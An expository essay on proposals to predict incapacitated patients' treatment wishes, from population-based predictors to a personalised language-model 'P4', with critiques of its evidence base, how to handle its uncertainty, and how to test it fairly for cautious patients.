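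*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces proposals for a statistical aid back to 2007. In Annette Rid and David Wendler's 2014 version, researchers would survey many people about imaginary medical situations, then predict a patient's wishes from characteristics such as her age, education and religion. Critics object that this treats her as a typical member of a group. The objection is particularly strong for attitudes to risk, because group averages are least accurate for an unusually cautious patient.

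Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor called the P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on a patient's emails, posts, health records and earlier treatment decisions, or on her answers to questionnaires and choice experiments. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how sure she would be. In one example, a 26-year-old woman is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The older predictor might show that most young women like her would want it stopped, while the P4 might predict from her own writing that she would want it continued.

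Some critics of the older predictor say that a machine fails to respect a patient because it can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that we don't require relatives to appreciate them either. If a husband correctly reports what his wife told him, doctors can act on it even if he never understood why she felt that way. Other critics say that patients may object to the method, such as a prediction based on their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor or exclude particular sources in advance. They leave open what to do when someone never gave permission.

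*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the proposal and offers a different AI tool. The proposal does have a problem with evidence. If a patient left clear statements about tube feeding, her family can read them without a model, while a prediction based only on her shopping records and holiday messages may be a guess. The P4 would be most useful where she left many scattered remarks that nobody has time to collect. Even then, it would need evidence of her attitude to medical risks in particular.

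A confident tone could hide a weak prediction, and Earp and colleagues want the P4 to report its uncertainty. But even an accurate probability doesn't settle the decision, which also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that the patient would want to stop tube feeding. If stopping against her wishes is twice as bad as continuing against them, the family should stop only when that chance is above two thirds, so they should continue for now. The patient may have had a view about which mistake is worse, and the model should look for evidence of it.

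### Testing whether AI advice fits the patient

In 2024, Earp and colleagues knew of no P4 that had been built or tested. Apart from a few informal experiments of their own, they also knew of no attempt to infer treatment preferences with language models. They based their optimism on other tasks, such as predicting people's film ratings or survey answers. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* continues to defend the idea, and stresses that often no option is medically superior, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

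A model that predicts patients' treatment choices is difficult to test because an unconscious patient can't confirm its predictions. Researchers can ask healthy people about imaginary treatments, hide some of their answers from the model, and see whether it predicts those answers better than a spouse does. People may choose differently when the illness is real, though this problem also affects relatives' predictions and advance directives.

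An assistant that advises patients who can still decide is easier to test, since they can say whether its recommendation suits them. But an overall rate of agreement would be misleading. If nine out of ten patients in Edith's position want surgery, an assistant that recommends surgery to everyone agrees with 90% of them but fails all those who, like Edith, don't want it. Researchers should report the results for cautious and bold patients separately. They could also keep the illness and the survival figures fixed, change only what the patient says about risk, and check whether the recommendation changes when it should.
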